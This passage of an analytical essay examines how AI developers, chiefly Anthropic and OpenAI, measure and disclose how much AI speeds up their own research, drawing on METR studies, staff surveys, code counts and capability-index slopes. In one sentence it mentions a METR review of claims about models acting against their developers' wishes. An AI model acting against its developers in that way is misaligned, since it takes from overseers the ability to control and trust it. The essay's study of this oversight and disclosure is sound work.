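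Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The 34 economists METR asked predicted a 39% cut, and the 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%. Although the programmers misjudged the effect of AI, they were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take long, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

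Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of the recordings and found that, with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. Of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, the evidence supported five: the programmers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were big and complicated, the AI was unreliable (they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions), and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Several of these are specific to old, large projects, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalising. The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and is a poor guide to those of late 2026.

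The programmers thought a task took 0.8 times as long with AI when it took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If an AI company's staff made the same proportional mistake today, a reported 3x speedup would really be about 2x. This extrapolation is crude, but it shows why a company that has only its staff's impressions could honestly doubt them.

### Why the trial became hard to repeat

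METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and called them an unreliable signal.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Implied speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
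| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Programmers had become much less willing to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

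Withholding tasks biases the result downwards. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts 30 of them to 15 minutes and the other 70 to 57 minutes, which saves 26% of his time. If he withholds 20 of the 30 tasks that AI would speed up most, the trial will show a saving of only 14%. This problem was already present on a smaller scale in the first trial. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he hadn't submitted tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI.

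Task times were also hard to measure in the second trial, because many programmers now start an AI agent on one task and work on another while they wait. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed programmers up materially, and by more than the raw data suggest, but that this kind of trial is "now unreliable".

An AI company can assign its own staff to a trial, whereas METR recruits volunteers. The company could also make some people work entirely without AI for a few weeks, which would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit. METR considered randomising people in this way but expected more of them to refuse, which is less of a problem for an employer.

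A trial would cost little in pay. The first covered about 490 hours of work, or roughly $74,000 at METR's rate. The bigger loss to the company is output. If AI makes researchers *U* times as fast and they do half their tasks without it, their output falls by 1 − 2/(1 + *U*) compared with using AI throughout. That is 9% when *U* is 1.2, 33% when it is 2 and 60% when it is 4, so developers with the largest speedups lose the most by running a trial. If trials were the only way to measure a speedup, developers without a measurement would tend to be the faster ones, whereas Dye's model treats them as average. Outsiders should then expect a somewhat larger speedup at a silent developer than the model suggests.

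### Asking staff, and reading their transcripts

A survey costs far less. METR paid about 70% of the 349 technical workers in its 2026 survey an average of $200 each, or about $49,000 in total. A company that surveys its own employees pays only for their time.

There is no obvious answer to how much more valuable AI has made someone's work. To estimate the gain, METR asked respondents how many months the same work would have taken without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI the team would have to hire instead, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. METR worded the first and third questions so that one answer should be roughly the reciprocal of the other, but the answers implied noticeably different gains. METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two of the questions. It could see the public output of two of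 them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

METR advises AI companies to ask about value rather than speed, and to ask managers or productivity researchers, who are more used to judging the value of other people's work. A company that followed this advice would collect better opinions, but it would still be relying on opinion alone.

A company can also estimate the speedup from its AI tools' records. METR (2026) did this with 5,305 transcripts of seven of its staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Dividing this estimate by the time the person actually spent gave time savings of 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person. The method doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but METR treats the results as a soft upper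 bound, because people use the tool where they expect it to help and for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. Such extra tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time in a sample from one staff member. The model's estimates were also typically only within two to three times of human estimates, and usually higher.

### Why faster coding need not mean much faster research

Trials, surveys and transcripts all measure individual uplift. To get from there to a research speedup, a developer has to allow for the steps that AI doesn't help with. Let *f* be the share of a project's time, before AI, that goes on steps AI speeds up, and let *g* be how many times faster those steps become. If the steps happen one after another and each still has to be done, the speedup of the whole project is

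*S* = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*g*)

1 − *f* is the fraction of the original time that stays the same, and *f*/*g* is the fraction the sped-up part still takes. In the twelve-week project at the start, *f* was a half. If AI made that half ten times as fast, *S* would be 1.82x. However fast AI made it, *S* could not exceed 1/(1 − *f*), which is 2x for this project.

An estimate of AI speedup depends on whether the share of time spent coding is measured before or after AI is adopted. METR's transcript study gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with AI at 4x and four hours in meetings at 1x. In those eight hours she does work that would once have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so her uplift is 2.5x. If coding had instead taken half her day before AI, the same 4x speedup would give an uplift of only 1.6x. A survey that asks "what share of your time do you spend coding?"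 can therefore produce a very misleading estimate, depending on whether people describe their working day before or after AI.

The formula is too strict for research as a whole, because researchers can partly replace one input with another. With more time and no more chips, they might design experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests a softer version, in which *U* is researcher uplift and *C* is the growth in computing power:

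research speedup = *U*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

The pace of research has no hard ceiling here, but doubling the researchers' speed multiplies it by only 1.46. Since a research speedup counts only what AI contributes, *C* stays at 1, and a 2x speedup requires the uplift of about 3.5x mentioned at the start. The two exponents are Greenblatt's rough estimates, and nobody has measured them well.

The same formula can convert answers to an unusual survey question into estimates of a speedup. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports what researchers said they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, separately, 40% of its headcount. On Greenblatt's exponents, losing 30% of computing power slows research by a factor of 1.17, and losing 40% of the people slows it by 1.32. If the researchers judged the trades correctly,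 the agents were speeding up their research by about that much. People usually report much larger speedups when asked for a multiple, though they may be no better at imagining a smaller team than at imagining work without AI.

### The eightfold rise in Anthropic's code

Counting code is the easiest method, because a company's software records every change and who made it. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared code as they had in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR argued from this figure, with a few assumptions, that individual uplift at Anthropic was above 2x.

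Kwa's simplest model of the research speedup is *U* = *M*^β, where *M* is the multiple by which code output rises and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. He assumes β is 0.5, so an eightfold rise in code output gives a speedup of 8^0.5, or 2.83x. This model assumes that code can be substituted for other work to a moderate degree, so he then varies the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is low when research needs code and other work together, and high when either can replace the other.

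Surprisingly, σ hardly matters. If it is 0.5, researchers with faster coding tools shift their time to other work, and spend only 17% of it on code. To produce eight times as much code in so little time, they must be coding about 23 times as fast, and the freed time raises their uplift to 2.75x. If σ is 3, they spend 95% of their time coding, so they need to be only 4.2 times as fast, and their uplift is 3.07x. Near σ = 1, the change in the logarithm of *U* is approximately

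β(1 − β) × ((ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*) × (σ − 1)

The middle term is zero when *M* is e², about 7.39, which is the one value at which the answer doesn't depend on σ. An eightfold rise happens to be close to that value, and its middle term is 0.08. Kwa says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

A strict bottleneck would make the eightfold rise impossible. If each unit of other work needed a fixed amount of code, researchers with instant coding could at most double the rest of their work, so they would need only twice as much code. Kwa takes this as evidence against strict bottlenecks. But the argument depends on researchers dividing their time in the way that best advances research. Someone who is sure that the bottlenecks are strict could instead conclude that most of the extra code is of little use.

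The eightfold rise in code probably overstates the rise in useful work. In METR's first trial, programmers who could use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for comparable tasks. Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold rise to about 4.4x. With that figure, his more detailed model, in which AI helps less with important code, gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x. People also write things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for watching their agents work, and some may code more because it has become fun.

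Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues at METR, put more weight on these objections. He wrote that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and a lot of it has very little value, real output may have risen by only about 2.5x, in which case the argument fails. Other readers replied that much of the new code probably belongs to products such as Claude Code, which earn money without advancing research, and that employees who know the company counts merged code have a reason to merge more. In the other direction, Kwa assumed that AI gives no help with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the 2.83x would rise to 3.22x.

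The table converts the same eightfold rise into a research speedup, using Kwa's simplest model and then Greenblatt's exponent.

| Rise in useful code | 30% of time on coding before AI | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x (every line counts) | 1.41x | 1.77x | 2.23x |
| 4.4x (allowing for wordiness) | 1.28x | 1.50x | 1.77x |
| 2.5x (Rush's figure) | 1.16x | 1.29x | 1.42x |

Even an outsider who knows the exact code count can therefore defend any speedup estimate from 1.2x to 2.2x. Kwa thinks Anthropic's internal data could resolve some of this uncertainty. The company could take a sample of old and new code, have a model remove every line that does nothing, and compare how much of each remains. It could also ask managers which of last month's changes they would have paid a person to write. Either would take a few people a few weeks, so a developer that has only counted its code has chosen to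 stop at a convenient point.

### Rating how much of the work AI leads

A developer can instead sort its research work by how much of it AI does. A rater reads a description of each piece of work and places it on a scale from no AI help to AI leading under human supervision, and the developer publishes the share of work at each level. Anthropic's index of research automation uses this method. The developer needs records of the work and a rater, and the ratings cost little if the rater is a model.

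The share of work that AI leads depends on how the developer weights the work. Suppose a team did 60 one-hour jobs and 40 ten-hour jobs, and AI led 50 of the one-hour jobs. AI led half of the jobs but only 11% of the hours, and both figures are correct.

Turning the share into a speedup is harder still. If AI led a quarter of the hours and did that work instantly, the formula above would give a speedup of at most 1.33x. The real speedup could be higher if AI-led work let the team try experiments it would otherwise have skipped, and there would be none if that work was never what held the project up. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code to run finished models, so the average over all tasks doesn't show which parts of research AI can take over. Ratings are better for tracking changes in how research is organised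 than for measuring how fast it is going.

### The slope of a capability index

The remaining method measures the models a developer produces rather than how its staff work. A capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The developer plots each model's index against its completion date and compares the slope in recent years with the earlier slope. If the index used to rise by 8 points a year and now rises by 16, the developer is progressing twice as fast. This is much closer to the definition of a research speedup than a code count is, and the developer already has the data because it runs benchmarks on every model.

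However, this measure relies on few models. If each score could be off by about 2 points either way, and five models were spread evenly over a year, the estimated slope would typically be off by about 2.5 points a year. A true doubling, from 8 to 16 points a year, could then show up as anything from 1.4x to 2.6x. The choice of the earlier period matters just as much. If the 8 points a year was the average of a slow year at 6 and a fast one at 10, a recent slope of 16 is 2.7 times the slow year's and 1.6 times the fast year's.

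METR used this method at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A March study in *Notes*, METR's list of its shorter studies, gives the first concern some support. It found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular coding benchmark's tests.

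The answer also depends on which models the index includes. Anthropic had published an acceleration of 1.7x, and METR got 1.9x because it added models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had jumped once and not changed lastingly. Outsiders can run benchmarks on released models, but they can't see the most recent points on the graph, which matter most.

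A steeper slope does not by itself show a research speedup, because AI may not have caused it. The company might have hired better people, found a good idea or started to add chips faster. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for half of the increase, the speedup is 1.5x, and if AI accounts for four fifths, it is 1.8x. Both figures are too low if AI was already helping in the earlier period. An analyst might draw the slope in a day, but METR spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews with staff to judge how much of the increase was due to AI, and it still described its answer as very uncertain.

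### Which methods make silence telling

| Method | Can outsiders check it? | Cost to the developer | Where "we don't know" is believable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Yes, if it publishes the data for each task | High, and higher the more AI helps | It may never have run one |
| Staff survey | Hardly, since the answers are opinions | Very low | What the answers are worth |
| Code counts | Only with access to the code | Almost none | How much of the code is useful |
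| Ratings of AI-led work | Only with a sample of the rated work | Low | What the share means for speed |
| Slope of an index | Yes for released models, no for internal ones | Low, but high for AI's part in it | How much of the slope is due to AI |

Trials produce the strongest evidence. METR published the data from both of its trials, so anyone can redo the analysis. But a trial measures individual uplift, and converting that to a research speedup depends on exponents that nobody has estimated precisely. The cheaper methods mostly produce evidence that outsiders have to take on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses Anthropic's case about the risks of automated research, notes that the review relied substantially on a staff survey, test suites and monitoring that Anthropic had not made public.

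How much outsiders can infer from silence about a method depends on how likely the developer is to have used it and on how much the result would tell them. Dye's version of the model for imprecise estimates combines the two. Suppose, as a guess, that half of developers have run a trial, and that outsiders would give its result 90% of the weight in their own estimate. If speedups are spread evenly from 1x to 3x, outsiders should estimate about 1.85x for a developer that is silent about trials. Nearly every developer has counted its code, say 96% of them, but if outsiders gave the count a weight of only 10%, silence would lower their estimate only from 2x to 1.93x. If 96% also know the slope of their index and outsiders would give it a weight of 50%, silence about the slope should lower the estimate to 1.67x. On these guesses, silence about the slope lowers the estimate more than silence about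 a trial, because the developer almost certainly knows the slope and outsiders would give it substantial weight.

Developers can fairly say that they don't know the exact figure. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI is speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". The methods above support his claim. But that doesn't justify publishing nothing, since a developer can publish a range, even a wide one. In November, METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration at about 2x and said the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3x and 3x.

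## What AI developers have measured, published and withheld

By November 2026, Anthropic had published several figures on how much AI speeds up its research and had let METR examine data that it kept from everyone else. OpenAI had published measurements relevant to its research speedup. Outsiders had much less information about speedups at the other developers. A developer's silence can mean different things depending on what it knows and what it would lose by publishing.

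### The lines developers drew for themselves

A developer has more reason to worry about its research speedup if its own safety policy sets obligations that depend on it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes Anthropic's threshold as a 2x research speedup, where AI helps the company make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

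Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every researcher at the company a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way for a model to be "Critical" is for a generation of model improvement to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a level for models that substantially accelerate AI progress compared with historical rates, but gives no number. Either company may have changed its wording since.

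A developer that measured a 1.9x speedup would be just below Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's upper one, but nobody could say whether it had crossed Google DeepMind's. If developers avoid results that trigger duties, Anthropic should be the most reluctant of the three to measure precisely near 2x. But it has published more than the other two, perhaps because outsiders can ask a company with a numerical threshold how close it is to reaching it.

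Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to the company's policy since the previous report. Statements from different months may therefore refer to different thresholds.

### From a staff survey to a count of code

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

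Small surveys give weak assurance even when everybody agrees. If 15 people out of a large staff all say that a model can't do something, up to 18% of the staff could still disagree, at the usual 95% confidence. With 14 people the limit would be 19%, so a miscount of one answer would hardly change the statistics. But it suggests that Anthropic hadn't checked the results very carefully.

METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI could speed up research a great deal while people still did part of every project, so staff at a company whose research had doubled in speed could truthfully answer that the model couldn't replace them. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence from outside the report, including METR's own evaluations. It recommended a bigger sample, finer answer options and better wording, none of which takes much effort.

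The next figure was a 4x gain in employees' productivity from Mythos, a more capable model. Anthropic said it took the figure seriously and found it consistent with its own experience, so Redwood Research asked to what extent it was the company's institutional view. On one reading, AI helped as much as if every employee could do all their work, including meetings, four times as fast. Using Greenblatt's exponents, that would be a research speedup of about 2.1x, just above Anthropic's threshold. Redwood Research thought a 4x gain of this kind very unlikely, and it also disputed how Anthropic converted the figure into a research speedup.

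Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, contains the code count that Kwa later analysed. Anthropic called the eightfold rise in that count "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" and wrote that it doesn't reward people for how many lines they write. Tom's Hardware lists other figures that Anthropic gave. Claude's success rate on the hardest, least specified coding tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. In a recurring test of making training code run faster, the result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

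Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public. A company about to sell shares has a reason to pick its most impressive measurements. But Anthropic also called its best-known number an overstatement, which a company that cared only about impressing investors would be unlikely to do.

### The August risk report and its private version

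Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August risk report, AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The risk report covered the period up to 15 July. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a trust that helps govern the company could have asked for an external review but had not.

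METR later read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's account of METR's findings, describes the private version as less certain than the public one. The private version's central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

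In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An Associated Press story published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

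If the standard error of Anthropic's estimate was 0.3x, an estimate of 1.95x would leave a 43% chance that the true speedup was above 2x. If Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high, and 1.8x was nearer the truth, the chance would still be 25%. "Not yet by a factor of 2" fairly summarizes the best estimate in both cases, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the company was clearly below its threshold.

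A reader as skeptical as the buyer in Milgrom's model would have made a better estimate than a trusting one. People read a risk report mainly to learn about danger, so they should assume that the developer wants to look slow and take a vague statement to mean the highest figure it allows. They would then read "significantly faster, but not by a factor of 2" as just under 2x, which is the figure in the private version. A trusting reader who thought anything from 1.2x to 2x equally likely would have guessed 1.6x.

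Some well-informed outsiders were less skeptical than that. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. But they may have formed these views before August, and may have had other reasons to doubt that AI was helping much.

### An index and two system cards

In September Anthropic published its index of research automation. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that its own models had done the rating.

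Using a company's model to rate that same company's models could bias the index, but the February figure limits how large the bias can be. If the rater wrongly counted 5% of ordinary work as led by Claude, the index would have shown at least 5% in February. Overgenerous rating can therefore explain very little of the 26%, unless the rater or the work changed in the meantime. Both may have changed, and a rater could be accurate about the short coding jobs of February but too generous about the long agent runs of August.

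The share of work led by AI is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic published direct estimates of the speedup separately, in its system cards, which describe how it tested each model. It estimated a speedup of 1.5x or more in the card for Opus 5.5, according to thezvi, and 1.7x in the later card for Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae.

"Less than 2x" in August and "at least 1.5x" in September are both consistent with a single estimate of, say, 1.9x. A skeptical regulator would read the first as 2x, and a skeptical investor would read the second as 1.5x. The statements may differ only because the documents framed the question differently. A risk report has to establish whether the company has crossed a threshold, while a lower bound is a cautious way to report a trend. Still, anyone who read only one of the documents would have had a very incomplete picture.

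### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, a few weeks before the company's planned stock market listing. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

Thezvi reproduces METR's summary of what it saw. The list includes:

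- benchmark scores for internal models
- data on the efficiency of training methods and on computing power
- staff surveys of AI uplift, team by team
- counts of code and spending on AI agents
- Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of AI speedup.

Anthropic refused a small number of requests because it considered the information too sensitive. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa.

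The main estimate comes from the slope of a capability index, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The recent points include three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says Anthropic finished training them between July and October. METR dated each model by the day most employees could use it, so the dates reflect when the models could first help with research.

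The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Most of METR's team settled on about 2x after also considering non-public evidence.

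METR also estimated how much of this acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR put AI's part at about 80% in October 2026, with substantial uncertainty, and thought other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

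If the pace of progress rose to 1.9x and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the research speedup was about 1.7x. The difference matters because Anthropic's line seems to count only acceleration attributable to AI. At the same 80% share, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25x for the speedup to reach 2x. If METR's interval is read as a rough spread of probabilities, there is about a 40% chance that the overall pace exceeded 2x, but only about a 20% chance that it exceeded 2.25x. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed its line already. People with the same evidence could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic's duties applied.

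Staff gave much higher figures in informal polls on the company's Slack. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very weak evidence. With Greenblatt's exponents, a 12x productivity uplift would mean a 3.9x research speedup, while a 1.7x speedup needs an uplift of only about 2.7x. Either the staff overestimated their gains more than fourfold, or much of the gain went to work that didn't make the next model better.

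### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning constraints such as chips or data that might stop research from accelerating further. Readers therefore know that METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but they can't see its reasons. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

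According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing secrets that would help rival developers move faster. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish added that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked giving others a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and wrote that the company was still weighing the decision.

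The commercial reason is a standard example of a proprietary cost. The safety reason also concerns rivals' use of the information, but the harm falls on the public as well as on Anthropic. Outsiders cannot separate the two reasons, because a company that cared only about its lead would have removed the same pages.

In another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report's claims about models acting against their developers' wishes. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A company that redacted whatever embarrassed it might well have cut something from this review. The comparison is imperfect because the reviewers worked only from the internal risk report and had much less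 secret material to reveal.

METR's right to disclose the redactions matters in Dye's model because if Anthropic could have removed evidence secretly, readers wouldn't have known whether it existed. Instead, they know that it exists and that METR took it into account, so a reader who trusts METR has no reason to adjust the 2x estimate for what is missing. Disclosing the redactions doesn't fully solve the problem, because they also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates, according to the Associated Press story carried by KSL.

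McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its safety policy. It had not done so by 5 November. The promise makes a long silence damaging to Anthropic, because outsiders now know that it has such an analysis and intended to release it.

### What OpenAI has published

In September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the stage it calls an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its statement on research acceleration also gives the agents' success rates and the trades staff would accept to keep the agents. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

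None of these is a research speedup. The trades come closest, converting to about 1.2x to 1.3x on Greenblatt's exponents. The intern milestone is a pass/fail result with a pass mark that OpenAI set itself. Outsiders learn that the system passed, but not by what margin or how much it sped up research. A seller in DeMarzo and colleagues' model would often be content with such a test.

OpenAI probably knows more than it has published. Its 2025 definition of "Critical" depends on how long a generation of model improvement takes, which the company can work out from its own development dates. It also runs benchmarks on models before release, so its staff could calculate a slope like Anthropic's in a day. It is much less certain whether anyone there has separated AI's contribution from the effects of hiring, new ideas and more chips. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that it hasn't measured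 its research speedup while knowing quite precisely how fast its models are improving.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

There is no known published measurement of research speedup from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer, though one could have gone unnoticed in a model card or a Chinese-language technical report. Google has told investors what share of its new code AI writes, but that figure does not measure research speedup.

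Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the AI agents that these companies use internally. Taking part doesn't show that Google or Meta has measured how much these agents speed up research. For both companies, as for xAI and the Chinese developers, the case for a high *p* rests on the general argument that a company training large models benchmarks them and counts its code.

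Anthropic's disclosures have two opposite effects on what outsiders infer from a rival's silence. They show that a developer can estimate its speedup from records it already has, which raises *p*, the probability that a rival has measured its own. They also suggest that speedups are higher than outsiders thought. Suppose that outsiders previously put a rival's *p* at 0.75 and its speedup anywhere from 1x to 3x, so that they would infer an average speedup of 1.67x from silence. If *p* rises to 0.84 and nothing else changes, they would infer 1.57x. If the whole range also moves up by a quarter of a point, they would infer 1.82x, which is higher than before the disclosures. A rival that had measured 1.7x and wanted to impress investors would then keep quiet, though it would have published the same figure a year earlier.

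### Four explanations for the gaps

The table sorts the record by what each developer appears to have done.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Speedup below 2x, at least 1.5x, then 1.7x; share of research led by Claude | Agents' success rates; the research intern milestone | Google's share of code written by AI |
| Measured and withheld | Most of the evidence behind METR's estimate; at first, how close the August estimate was to 2x | Probably the pace of its unreleased models | Unknown |
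| Measured loosely | Individual uplift, by survey and Slack poll | What staff would give up to keep agents | Unknown |
| Not measured rigorously | AI's part in the acceleration | Probably the same | Unknown |

The difficulty of measuring speedups best explains the last row. METR had eleven weeks, the company's data and help from two researchers who, it believed, knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration, and it still had to rely on a subjective figure of 80% for AI's part. A developer that says it can't give an exact speedup is therefore believable. Difficulty doesn't explain why Anthropic's public and private August reports differed, since the company had the same evidence for both.

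The burden of measuring explains less. It may be why METR's summary of the data lists no randomised trial, since a developer loses more output by running one the more AI helps. But a larger survey in February would have taken very little effort, and the slope of the index was easy to measure. Anthropic also gave METR a lot of its specialists' time, which it could easily have refused as too great a burden.

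Protecting secrets explains the November redactions well. If it is mainly the details that would help rivals, a developer should be willing to show them to an assessor in confidence and allow the headline result to be published, as Anthropic did. Secrecy explains August less well. Telling readers that the speedup might plausibly exceed 2x gives a rival no method to copy. It might persuade a rival to spend more on research agents, but less than three months later Anthropic allowed METR to publish a figure of about 2x.

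Deliberate ambiguity would also explain the difference between the two August versions. A company has a reason to write "less than two" when its staff think "about two" if it is near a threshold that triggers duties and the public is debating whether AI is moving too fast. The difference could also be innocent, since Anthropic's best estimate was below 2x, it thought that estimate was probably too high, and people often cut qualifications when they shorten documents.

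Suppose outsiders initially see a 20% chance that a developer shades its public wording. If a developer that does so would leave out such a sentence 90% of the time, and one that doesn't would leave it out 40% of the time, the omission raises that chance to 36%. If there is a 30% chance that a developer that shades its wording would invite an assessor who is free to contradict it, and a 60% chance that another developer would, METR's visit lowers the figure to 22%. These percentages are guesses, but the two pieces of evidence do point in opposite directions, and neither is strong.

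There is no direct public evidence of strategic non-measurement at an AI developer, such as a memo rejecting a study because of what it might find, or testimony from an employee whom managers told not to run one. Without a lawsuit to bring out such records, outsiders would not expect to see them whether or not any developer had behaved this way.

Anthropic is mainly withholding information that outsiders know it has. It has specialists who measure the acceleration, it makes forecasts for its next model, and it acknowledges that it redacted a lot. In Dye's model, a silent firm is protected by outsiders' doubt about whether it has any information, and there is little such doubt about Anthropic. That doubt matters much more for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for which METR has not published a comparable assessment. Any of the four explanations could account for what those two companies have not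 disclosed.

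## Rules that change the value of not knowing

Governments, investors and developers can make rules that change what a developer gains by not knowing its research speedup. In the model, a rule can do this by changing the net cost of a study, the value outsiders give to silence, or *p*, and a rule that improves one of these often worsens another. The examples below still assume that speedups are spread evenly from 1x to 3x, that *p* is 0.75 unless a rule changes it, and that each 1x of believed speedup is worth $1 billion to a developer.

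### Duties to report what a developer already has

As shown earlier, if every developer obeys a duty to disclose, developers are no longer under pressure to measure, because outsiders then estimate a silent developer's speedup at 2x. If running a study lowers a developer's payoff by a net 0.1x, every developer measures and publishes without the duty, but none measures with it, so outsiders learn nothing.

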